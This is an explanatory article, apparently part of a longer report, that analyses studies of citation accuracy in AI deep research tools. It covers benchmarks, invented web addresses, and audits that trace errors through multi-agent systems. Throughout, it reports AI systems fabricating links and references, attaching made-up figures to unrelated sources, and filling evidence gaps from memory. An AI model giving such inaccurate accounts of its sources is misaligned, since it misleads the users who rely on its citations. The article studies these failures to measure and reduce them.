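Long documents could also lower the scores. Onweller and colleagues mention the limit of 5,000 characters, roughly 800 English words, only for the topic check, but in their outline of the procedure both checks use the same page text. If the limit applied to both, a judge checking the governor's 90-page evaluation for the maths results might get only the introduction and mark the results as missing.

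The team doesn't report how often its hand reviews agreed with the judge. It also doesn't name the judge model, so readers can't tell whether the judge was scoring reports by a model from its own family.

The results apply to the team's own agent. A commercial tool can use the same model but add steps that affect the citations. In Anthropic's 2025 design, for instance, a separate agent added a link only where a document directly supported the text, which should raise the score. A tool that writes longer reports or summarises pages more heavily could score lower.

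### More searching and less support

The team also tested whether more research produces better citations. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different limits on the number of tool calls. The share of citations that passed the support check fell for both:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
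| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, more than 92% of links opened and more than 92% of pages were on topic.

The average drop of about 42% that the team reports is in percentage points, the mean of a 61.9-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22.1-point fall for Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 28%. The two models ended far apart, with Opus 4.6 still above half and GPT-5.4 at one in six.

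The numbers in the left-hand column are limits on calls, and a model can stop before it reaches them. Opus 4.6's results hardly changed between the limits of 50 and 150. It may have coped well with the extra material, or it may have stopped searching at around 50 calls and gathered no extra material.

The samples look small here too. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of sentence-and-citation pairs at each limit, but some can be estimated from the percentages. GPT-5.4's first score, 78.6%, matches 11 out of 14. At limits of 10 calls or more, fewer than 50 pairs per limit could produce all of Opus 4.6's scores. With 45 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, so the decline from 69.2% to 57.9% could be due to chance.

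GPT-5.4's final score is based on more data, since its percentages are possible only with at least 120 pairs. But pairs from the same report aren't independent. If GPT-5.4 answered 30 questions in the main test, it averaged about 72 link checks per report. At that rate, 120 pairs would come from about two reports, and one bad report could lower the score a lot.

The main results are also hard to reconcile with the experiment. Onweller and colleagues write that the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls in the main test, but don't specify whether this is per question or in total. If it's per question, GPT-5.4 searched extensively and still scored 47.7%, higher than it did at any limit of 10 or more in the experiment. If it's the total for 30 questions, the models made only two to seven calls per question. A typical run of Google's tool makes about 80 searches, so the main results would then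 reflect much shallower research than a commercial product does.

The experiment still gives no sign that more searching improves citations. It is weaker evidence for how quickly they get worse.

### Is it information overload?

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They argue that as a model reads more pages, it has more facts to keep apart and is more likely to attach one to the wrong source. They point out that the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic while support for the claims fell, so the model was still finding suitable pages but using them badly. Anthropic's observation that models recall material less accurately as the context window fills fits this explanation.

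The timing of the drop fits less well with the idea that too many sources overwhelm the model. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, when it had relatively little to read, and only 9 more between 10 and 100. The team says even a modest increase in sources can overwhelm a model, but at least four other explanations are possible.

With two tool calls, a model can do little more than search once, open one page and stay close to what it found. With 50, it can compare countries, combine figures and draw conclusions, which are harder to support with a single page. The reports at different limits probably contained different claims, so a lower score doesn't show that the model got worse at citing the same claims.

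The scoring rules could lower the score for longer research even if the model understood the pages equally well. If longer research leads to longer paragraphs with one link at the end, the parser will pair more sentences with pages not meant to support them. Combining more sources also creates more sentences that no single page fully supports. Deeper searches may turn up longer documents, where any limit on the text would matter more.

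An agent with many sources may keep only a short extract or summary of each one. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how the length of these extracts affects citation support, using a small model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote cited answers to 63 research questions. When it saw 1,500 characters per source instead of 400, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58% with papers the system had found itself, and from 37% to 58% with papers known to be relevant.

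The model's citations improved when it had nearly four times as much text from each source. They should have gotten worse if overload were the whole explanation. Most of the gain came with the first increase, from 400 to 800 characters. However, this model could handle only about 8,000 tokens at once, far less than a deep research run takes in, so overload might still occur with more text. Chaganti also reviews earlier studies in which showing models more text made their citations worse.

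Chaganti's results also lend some support to the idea that better sources can lower a support score by prompting harder claims. With 400-character extracts, the model scored lower on support when it had the relevant papers than when it had the ones the system had found. Chaganti suggests that the relevant papers led it to attempt harder claims, which it couldn't fully support from such short extracts.

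*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors that agents make during research. One is filling gaps in the evidence with what the model learned in training, often because the question demands a particular structure. If the governor asks for a table of ten countries and the tool finds data for seven, the model may supply the other three from memory and cite a page that is on the topic but doesn't support the figures. Larger reports have more such gaps. Another error is drifting from the original question as material accumulates, which is close to what Onweller and colleagues mean by overload. Gap-filling instead comes from having too little information.

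Overload would be a reason to search less, short extracts a reason to keep more of each page, and gap-filling a reason to let the model leave a cell blank. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the team scored only the finished reports, whereas audits such as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) check the work of each agent within a system. A more direct test would be to give a model the pages it needs for a fixed set of claims, then add irrelevant pages and see whether its citations got worse. If they did, that would be much better evidence of overload.

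### Why DeepResearch Bench gives higher figures

Du and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Metastone, tested the commercial products directly. They collected the products' reports in April and May 2025. Specialists wrote the 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, to match the range of subjects in about 44,000 real research requests.

A model judge picks out each factual statement that has a citation and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. It then reads the page and decides whether it gives enough evidence for the statement. For each report, the score is:

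citation accuracy = supported statements / all cited statements

The final score is the average across the 100 tasks, and a report with no citations counts as zero.

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
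| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro with search | 39.4% | 8.4 |

The four deep research tools scored between 78% and 90%. An ordinary chat model with web search had the highest score, 94%, and another scored 39%.

These percentages look much better than the PwC results, but a long report can still contain many bad citations. Gemini's figures imply about 137 cited statements per report, roughly 25 of them unsupported. Perplexity's figures imply about 35, with three or four unsupported. A reader looking for every error would have far more to check in the Gemini report, but would also get more than three times as many supported statements.

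The two tests pair claims with links differently, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. In the paragraph about phone bans, Du and colleagues' judge might extract only the statement about maths results and so give a score of 100%, where the PwC parser gives 50%. The averaging method can also affect the score. If one report has 100 citations and half are good, and another has two and both are good, the average of the two reports' scores is 75%, but only 52 of the 102 citations, or 51%, are good.

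The judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain much of it. Du and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with people's on 100 pairs, and it matched 96% of their "support" decisions and 92% of their "not support" decisions. At those rates, its errors would have changed OpenAI's score by less than two points.

The two tests also covered different systems. DeepResearch Bench covers finished products from spring 2025, while the PwC test covers newer models in an agent the researchers built. Neither measures how often the current version of a commercial tool cites a page that doesn't support its claim.

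### The claims that have no citation

Perplexity's 90% on DeepResearch Bench is far from its result in the DeepTRACE audit described earlier, where 97.5% of the relevant statements from its deep research tool had no support in any listed source. The audit took place a few months later, so the tool may have changed. The tests also use different denominators, since DeepResearch Bench divides by the statements that have a citation and DeepTRACE divides by all relevant statements. If a report makes ten relevant statements, and its only source supports just the one that cites it, DeepResearch Bench's method gives 100% and DeepTRACE's gives 10%.

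A tool can therefore raise its citation accuracy by citing less. Chaganti tried several ways of repairing finished reports, such as removing unsupported claims or attaching citations to different sources. These repairs raised the share of supported claims, but the reports then cited fewer of the papers they should have cited.

*DREAM* (2026) shows how much citation quality depends on the system around the model. It tested an open-source research agent from Smolagents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent scored highest of three systems for factual accuracy and writing quality, but less than 5 out of 100 for citation integrity because it rarely connected its claims to sources. The same model in the PwC agent, which had instructions to cite, produced a cited report for 93% of questions, and 54% of its citations passed the support check.

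### What DRACO means by citation quality

*DRACO* (2026) is the benchmark mentioned earlier that Perplexity helped create and that ranked Perplexity's tool first. The best system scored 64.6% on citation quality, which measures how well a report met experts' expectations about which sources to cite, not the percentage of its citations that were accurate.

DRACO has 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's tool. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, averaging 39 criteria, about five of which concern citations. Most of these five award points for citing primary sources, and the rest deduct points for faults. A model judge decides whether the report meets each criterion. The report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total weight of all the positive criteria. Scores below zero count as zero.

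For example, the governor's rubric might give 10 points for citing the national evaluation, 10 for citing the large study that found no effect, and 5 for citing the ministry's guidance, and deduct 5 for relying on a company that sells phone lockers. A report that cites the evaluation and the guidance but also relies on the company would get 10 points out of 25, or 40%. It would get that score even if every link supported its claim, since the grading procedure doesn't include opening the cited pages and comparing them with the text.

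DRACO can detect some omissions better than the other two tests because its rubric can name a source that the report should have used. But a report could cite the right document for the wrong finding and still earn the points for citing it.

| System | Citation quality, by weight | Citation criteria passed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 64.6% | 75.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.5) | 62.5% | 76.0% |
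| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 56.2% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 51.5% | 64.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 45.8% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 42.1% | 55.2% |

In the right-hand column, all criteria have equal weight and each avoided fault counts as a pass. This raises every score by more than 10 points and reverses the order of the top two.

The team also made the tasks difficult on purpose. It started from requests where users seemed unhappy with an earlier answer, and an expert had to revise the rubric for any task on which Perplexity's tool scored above 90%. The absolute scores therefore depend partly on how hard the team chose to make the test.

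Which of the two Claude models did better depended on the measure. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 14 points on citation quality in DRACO, but trailed it by 23 points in the PwC test on whether cited pages supported the claims. The agents and questions also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a model could well get better at finding primary sources while getting worse at matching sentences to them.

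| Test | What earns credit | Systems | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | A page supports a sentence paired with it, including earlier sentences without a citation | 11 leading models in the researchers' own agent | 39% to 77% |
| DeepResearch Bench | A page supports a statement that cites it | Four commercial tools in spring 2025 | 78% to 90% |
| DRACO, citation quality | The report cites primary sources that experts asked for and avoids listed faults | Five deep research configurations and two models with search | 42% to 65% |

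### Results since the spring of 2026

Steel.dev, a website that tracks AI benchmarks, lists DRACO results up to June 2026. The highest is 86.4%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, compared with 70.5% for the best system in the original study. These are overall scores, and only about one in eight of DRACO's criteria concerns citations, so the improvement could come mostly from better facts or analysis.

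The choice of judge also affects the scores. In the original study, the same reports from the top system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four places stayed the same, but OpenAI's o3 tool and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places lower down. Anthropic used its own Opus 4.6 as the judge for Mythos 5. Steel.dev lists two results for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 80.4% with Opus 4.6 as the judge and 58.8% in another company's test with a Gemini judge.

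Claude Fable 5 scored 65.3% in that other test, 21 points below Mythos 5. Yet according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and Fable 5 adds safeguards. Those safeguards blocked seven of the 100 tasks, and the score excludes those seven. The remaining difference must come largely from the judge and the way each company ran the model.

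In November, *DRBench Pro* (2026) warned that comparisons between benchmarks must account for experimental settings, model versions and how the measures are defined. In its results, OpenAI's o3 tool had higher overall coverage than Sonar Deep Research, a version of Perplexity's tool, but in DRACO, Perplexity's main product finished well ahead of the o3 tool.

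## Citations to web addresses that never existed

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested links cited by ten AI systems. They estimated that 3% to 13% of the links, depending on the system, pointed to pages that had never existed. Google's deep research tool had the highest rate, and OpenAI's had one of the lowest.

The links came from reports that Du and colleagues had collected for DeepResearch Bench in spring 2025. The reports covered 23 systems, but the data for 13 were unusable. Claude's Research feature, for example, had yielded only one address, and three other systems appeared to have invented every address, which suggested that they hadn't searched the web. The remaining ten systems were two deep research tools and eight ordinary models with web search, which together had cited 23,269 addresses.

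### Dead or invented

A website responds to each page request with a numeric code, such as 200 if the page is there, 404 if it can't find the page and 403 if it refuses access. The team's program requested every address and counted a link as broken if it got no answer or any error code except 403, which many websites, especially those of academic publishers, send to automated visitors. It then used the Wayback Machine test described earlier to sort the broken links into stale and invented ones.

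Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links lower bounds, partly because they left out links whose status was unclear. But gaps in the archive push the estimates up.

Results from Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, help gauge the size of this problem. They applied a similar test to links from real chatbot conversations donated by users. ChatGPT had cited 159,580 addresses returned by its search tool, and the test labelled 2% of them as invented, even though a model is unlikely to have made up an address it was given. An estimate of 3% may therefore include many real pages that disappeared without leaving a copy, but 13% is much harder to explain this way.

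### Google's tool and OpenAI's

| System | Links checked | Broken | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
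| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research tools invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models. But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini. OpenAI's tool invented a smaller share of its links than any ordinary model from OpenAI or Google. The results are good evidence that Google's product had a problem in spring 2025, but they don't support strong conclusions about deep research tools in general.

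Gemini's reports averaged 113 links, so a typical one had about 15 invented addresses, while OpenAI's averaged 41 links and had one or two. GPT-4o with search invented a larger share of its links than OpenAI's deep research tool, but it cited only about four pages per answer, so roughly one answer in three would have contained an invented address.

Stale links, which point to pages that no longer exist, are less worrying than invented ones because a search index can still list those pages. About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research tool were stale. OpenAI's four ordinary models had about 110 broken links between them, none of them stale. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models made up some addresses instead of taking them from search results, but the researchers can't see inside the systems to confirm it.

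Invented links could also make the citation accuracy scores in DeepResearch Bench too high, if its judge skipped statements whose cited pages didn't exist. If invented links had as many statements attached as other links, counting the skipped statements as failures would lower Gemini's score from 81.4% to about 71% (0.814 × 0.867) and OpenAI's from 78.0% to about 75%, which would put OpenAI ahead.

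### Differences by field

To compare subjects, the team put 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields to three newer models with ordinary web search. This produced 168,021 addresses, of which about 8% were broken. The table has some of the highest and lowest fields:

| Field | All three models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
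| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Psychology | 10.2% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Engineering and technology | 6.1% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |

These rates cover all broken links, both stale and invented. The team also took the addresses from the data each search tool returned, not from the text of the answers. The differences are therefore better evidence about the search tools and the web pages in each field than about what models make up.

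Rao and colleagues suggest that medical links break often because health organisations move or delete pages as their guidelines change. That would affect all three models, but Claude's rate in medicine was more than three times Gemini's, so the search index behind each model probably matters too.

### How a tool can browse and still invent an address

In some designs, the model writes a web address one token at a time, as it writes all its text. It has to copy a long string exactly, and one wrong character usually breaks the link.

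In the phone-ban run, the model might open the ministry's final evaluation early and keep only a note of its title and findings. By the time it writes the report, the evaluation's address is no longer in its context window. It can still write an address that looks right, based on the ministry's website and the way the ministry names its documents.

A model can get an address wrong even when it is in the context window, because addresses on the same website are often nearly identical. For example, a model that has opened two documents whose addresses end in "phones-interim-evaluation" and "attendance-final-evaluation" might combine them into "phones-final-evaluation", which doesn't exist. Rao and colleagues think this blending may explain why a tool that reads many pages can invent more addresses. A model can also guess the address of a page from its training without opening anything.

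They suggest that OpenAI's tool may do better because it cites only pages it has visited. To protect against data theft, OpenAI stopped the model from opening addresses it had made up, but that doesn't show that OpenAI applied the same rule to citations.

Developers can avoid most copying errors by having the model cite short codes instead of web addresses. The program assigns each page a code and later replaces it with the real address. The model can still cite the wrong page, but it can't misspell the address of the right one.

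Google's developer version also keeps links separate from the text. According to a user's post on Google's developer forum, *Deep Research agent*, it usually returns a report and a list of addresses, each with the start and end of the passage it belongs to. The addresses redirect through a Google server, so Google's search system probably supplies them. Once, the list was missing, and the user suspected the agent hadn't searched at all.

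### ReportBench and its two examples

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had described an invented link the previous August. The team, at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, wanted to compare AI reports with work by experts. It collected 678 published survey papers, which review the research on a subject, and used a model to write questions that each survey would answer. One of the 100 questions in the final test asks for advances in radar data for self-driving cars, using only papers from before April 2025. The questions also forbid citing the original survey, because some models had ignored the date limit and found it.

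The main score is the share of a report's references that also appear in the survey's own list. In July 2025, OpenAI's tool scored 38.5% and Gemini's 14.5%. Real, relevant papers don't count if the survey left them out, so a low score doesn't mean that the other references were invented. The surveys cite 153 papers on average, and both tools found only 3% to 4% of them. In a separate check, the cited pages agreed with 79% of OpenAI's statements and 73% of Gemini's.

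The invented link came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools the researchers had added, not from Gemini Deep Research. The model wrote that cameras on buses can estimate the number of passengers, and linked to a paper called "Vision-Based In-Vehicle Crowd Monitoring" on ResearchGate, a website where academics share their work. The address had a publication number and the words of the title, as real ResearchGate addresses do, but the page did not exist.

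The other example came from OpenAI's deep research tool. Its report credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a way of training models to write database queries, in which the model earns a point if its query returns the right answer. The link worked, so a program that checks links would find nothing wrong. The linked paper did describe a reward scheme for such queries, but Kulkarni was not one of its authors. Kulkarni had published on the subject in a different paper, which the report didn't cite. Li and colleagues suspect that the name came from the deep research model's training data.

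### Later systems

Weiss, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lacuna*, used 25 machine-learning questions based on ReportBench to test four research agents, including their own:

| System | References also in the expert survey | Report quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lacuna Deep Research | 33.9% | 7.82 |
| GPT-Researcher | 29.0% | 5.24 |
| STORM | 25.0% | 2.90 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 5.5% | 7.42 |

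None of the newer systems matched the 38.5% that OpenAI's tool had scored a year earlier, but the questions were different, so this doesn't show that they are worse. LangChain's agent had by far the least overlap with the experts' references but nearly the highest mark for quality, so readers who judged its reports by how good they seemed would have had little warning about the sources.

Invented addresses seem rarer in newer chat models. When Amani and colleagues gave the same questions to several 2026 models, their test flagged 0.1% of the search results that Grok 4.3 cited, 0.2% for GPT-5.3 and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the improvement may come from their stricter test, which flagged an address only if it returned a code meaning that the page was missing or gone. Rao and colleagues also counted other errors and failed connections. Neither Weiss's team nor Amani's tested the current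 deep research tools from Google or OpenAI, so it's unclear whether Gemini's 13% has fallen.

### Correcting links with a program

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a link checker that is only 83 lines long. According to PyPI's *urlhealth* page, it works like this:

1. It requests the address.
2. If the website returns code 200, it labels the link live.
3. If the website returns 404, it searches the Wayback Machine. If there is a copy, it labels the link dead and supplies the archived address. If there isn't, it labels the link likely hallucinated.
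4. If it gets any other code or can't connect, it labels the link unknown.

A model can run the checker on its own links, replace those that fail and check the replacements. The researchers tried this with three models on 435 of the specialists' questions:

| Model | Broken links without the checker | Broken links with it | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
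| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

This is a large improvement for such a simple tool, but the unknown links may include more failures than the checker confirmed. The team opened 600 unknown links from the uncorrected answers in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown links were dead after correction, they would add about 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to each model's rate of broken links.

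Some invented addresses are particularly likely to be classed as "unknown". If a model makes up a whole website, there is no server to return a 404, so the connection fails. ResearchGate often blocks automated visitors, so the checker might also have missed the invented paper about buses.

The model also has to act on the checker's results. In an early trial with the smaller GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of links in the final answers were still broken. The model ran the checker but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. The researchers didn't try the method on a deep research tool, where a model might have more than 100 links to correct.

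The company running the tool can check citations more directly, because it knows which pages the tool retrieved. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a program that does this for AI-Q, the chipmaker's research agent. The program compares every citation with the sources the agent retrieved, removes addresses it can't verify and records each decision. According to NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, this step runs after the final report is written. The check needs no outside archive, and it can catch an invented website or an invented address on a site that blocks visitors. A reader with only the finished report couldn't do this small, automated form of process review.

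### What remains after the links work

Invented addresses are the easiest citation failure for software to catch because a program only has to check whether the address works or is on a list. Deciding whether a page supports a claim requires interpreting both, and judging a source also requires some knowledge of the subject.

References without links, such as the invented ones in the consultancy reports, are harder to check because a reader may have only a title and an author to search for. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five programs that look for invented academic references. The programs often gave useful warnings, but they sometimes misread references or gave inconsistent results, and their databases were incomplete.

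A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and automatic correction could produce more such links. If the governor's report cites an invented evaluation as evidence that maths results rose, the checker flags the address. The model might then find a real evaluation and correct the sentence, or it might keep the sentence and link to another page about phone bans. The report would pass the link check either way. Rao and colleagues measured whether the new links worked, but not whether the pages supported the claims.

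A reader who clicks on an invented address has a reason to doubt the sentence that cites it. If a program deletes the address but keeps the sentence, the claim still has no source and the reader loses that warning.

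## Tracing an error back through the run

To find out how an error got into a report, someone has to look at what the tool searched for, what came back, and what its agents wrote down and passed on. A program can show that a link is dead, and a careful reader can show that a page doesn't support a claim, but neither can tell from the finished report how the claim got there.

This material can make an audit much more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study by Luo and colleagues (not the paper on planted web pages) of hidden flaws in the methods of two AI research systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time. With files from the work itself, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The cases were balanced, so guessing would presumably have scored about 50%.

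Those systems write up their own research, while deep research tools mostly report what other people have found. Two papers from August 2026 examined deep research systems. One traced errors in the report back to the agent that made them, and the other replaced a single step and measured what changed.

### Finding the agent that made the mistake

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by researchers at Bar-Ilan University and the University of North Carolina, covers the three open-source systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: NVIDIA's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. As in Anthropic's 2025 design, subagents write notes for a lead agent, which produces the report. The systems' search tools return extracts or summaries of web pages. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report for the lead agent to edit.

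The team took 20 questions from the benchmark and collected the texts that passed between the agents. It had to write code for each system to do this. It then picked out the sentences in each report that needed a citation but had none that supported them, and traced each one back:

1. A model judge looks through everything the lead agent received and copies out the passages that support the sentence. A program confirms that the passages are really there. If they don't fully support the sentence, the lead agent has hallucinated.
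2. If they do, the judge checks whether the passages came with citations. Relying on a passage without one counts as an error.
3. The judge then looks at the sentence's own citations. The lead agent may have dropped them all, or kept some but not the ones it needed.
4. If the lead agent passes every test, the judge goes to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and starts again. The trace ends at the first agent with an error, or at a web page.

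The judge compares each agent's writing only with what that agent received, so a lead agent that accurately repeats a subagent's mistake isn't blamed for it. The team also used the text of each web page as the system had retrieved it, so paywalls and deleted pages, which cause trouble for outside link checkers, didn't matter.

In AI-Q's reports, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The table's middle column is based on a sample of each agent's sentences, whether or not they affected the report, while the right-hand column covers only errors that reached the reader.

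| Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q, lead agent | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q, subagents | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q, search tool's summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent, lead agent | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent, reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent, subagents | 46.6% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit, lead agent | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit, subagents | 50.0% | 0% |

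AI-Q's subagents made far more mistakes than its lead agent, but the trace attributed far fewer of the report's errors to them. One reason is that the lead agent doesn't use everything the subagents write. Another is that the trace runs backwards and stops at the first mistake it reaches. If a subagent invents a finding and the lead agent repeats it without a link, the trace attributes the error only to the lead agent. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the lead agent did something wrong, and some of those may have begun earlier.

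*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses the opposite rule for questions with a definite answer and looks for the earliest step that led to the wrong answer. That rule would attribute the invented finding to the subagent. Developers might want to apply both rules, since correcting the subagent would still leave a lead agent that loses links.

About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's lead agent were citation errors, where the claim was in its notes but the link was missing or inadequate. The rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every stage, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the lead agent often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it. The team suspects that the strength of the model matters more than how a system divides the work, but it didn't test this by swapping models within a system.

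The automatic method was reasonably good at the last step, which compares the report with what the lead agent received. Graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports. The judge gave the same label for 76% of them and agreed with the students on the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. The students didn't check the earlier steps. If the judge found the right passages 75% of the time at each of three steps, and its mistakes were independent, it would trace the whole path correctly only 42% of the time (0.75³). Most traces ended at the lead agent, so the totals are more reliable than the longer individual traces.

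Based on this diagnosis, the team made two simple changes to AI-Q and tested them separately on 50 questions. In one, they told the lead agent not to use information without citations. In the other, they gave it extracts from web pages instead of the subagents' notes, because only 3.8% of the extracts had mistakes. Each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 65% to 70%, and the overall quality score stayed about the same. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so chance could account for some of the gain.

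With the instruction, sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the lead agent's errors, but other citation errors rose from about 22% to 47%. The lead agent may have replaced some missing citations with inadequate ones, which are harder for readers to notice.

### From a search result to the final sentence

One of AI-Q's reports covered the US Space Force's work in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. It included a claim that the search tool had made up, and the claim survived two rewrites:

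1. **The web pages.** The search returned pages about a new Space Force office for cislunar programmes and a test of Oracle-M, a system for tracking objects in that region.
2. **The search tool's summary.** An outside search service wrote a single answer from those pages. According to this answer, the office would share tracking data with NASA and allied countries, and the test had confirmed that the data would go into joint databases. None of the pages contained either commitment.
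3. **The subagent's note.** The subagent wrote that the office would put the data into joint databases, and attached the two links that had come with the answer.
4. **The report.** The lead agent wrote that the Space Force had "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA is space situational awareness, or knowing what is in orbit and where). It attached three links.

The subagent and the lead agent both passed the test, because each accurately repeated what it received. A reader would see three working links to real articles on the subject. Someone who read all three could discover that none contained the claim, but would probably blame the model that wrote the report. The record shows that the error came from the search service's summary, so a developer would know to distrust the service's other summaries too.

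This path was rare in the sample, where the search tool accounted for 0.4% of errors, or one of about 236. But 62% of the sampled sentences in its summaries contained mistakes, so the lead agent may have picked accurate ones by chance.

In another trace, the rewriting made an error harder to find. A subagent invented a procedure for scheduling changes in computing capacity, including commands, and cited Google's official documentation for it. A reader who tried the commands would have quickly discovered the error, but the lead agent reduced them to a vague recommendation to use "managed capabilities" and kept the link.

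Process review can also catch a problem that output review would partly miss. AI-Q's lead agent described a Japanese study of how much consumers would pay for safer food and added points that weren't in its notes. Some of those points appear on the page it cited, but the team suspects that they came from the model itself, presumably from its training. A reader who checked the page would find those points there and have no reason to suspect another source.

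### Replacing only the writing step

In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) located the errors by experiment. The first part is an audit called ClaimProbe, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It measures unsupported claims, claims credited to the wrong source, the state of the citations, and how many of the necessary facts the report includes.

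The last measure can catch some omissions. If the tool retrieved the large study that found no effect from phone bans but left it out of its report, an auditor with the retrieved evidence can find the study and ask why it is missing.

Wu found that strong systems could omit key evidence and credit claims to the wrong source while their scores on ordinary rubrics stayed stable. A report can earn points for covering the subject and reaching a sensible conclusion, and a few wrong links may barely affect the total.

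The second part, ClaimWriter, replaces the component that writes the report. It extracts claims from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from them, keeping each claim linked to its source. For the governor, it might extract "maths results rose among the lowest-attaining pupils", link it to the national evaluation, and place it in a section on differences between pupils. The sentence in the report would then come from that entry rather than from a general note about phone bans.

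Wu put ClaimWriter into three existing systems and changed nothing else. Unsupported content fell by 62% to 78%. The reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts, and their overall quality stayed about the same.

The searches were the same before and after, so most of the unsupported content must have been preventable at the writing stage. This fits the AI-Q result and is stronger evidence in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a rule for assigning blame. Companies therefore have a reason to work on how their tools turn evidence into prose, as well as how they search.

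The result doesn't rule out errors in the earlier steps, though. ClaimWriter extracts its own facts from the sources, so it may avoid errors from bad notes as well as from bad drafting. ClaimProbe checks reports against the evidence the system retrieved, so a report that accurately repeats figures from a company selling phone lockers would score well. ClaimProbe and ClaimWriter also come from the same paper and both work claim by claim, which may favour ClaimWriter.

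### What a user's activity record leaves out

Both papers relied on full intermediate data. To trace the Space Force claim, a user would need the pages, the search service's answer and the subagent's note. The activity record OpenAI published at launch, with its unlabelled marks and short summaries, would not have helped. A list of pages opened might even have made the claim seem more credible by confirming that the system had retrieved the articles it cited.

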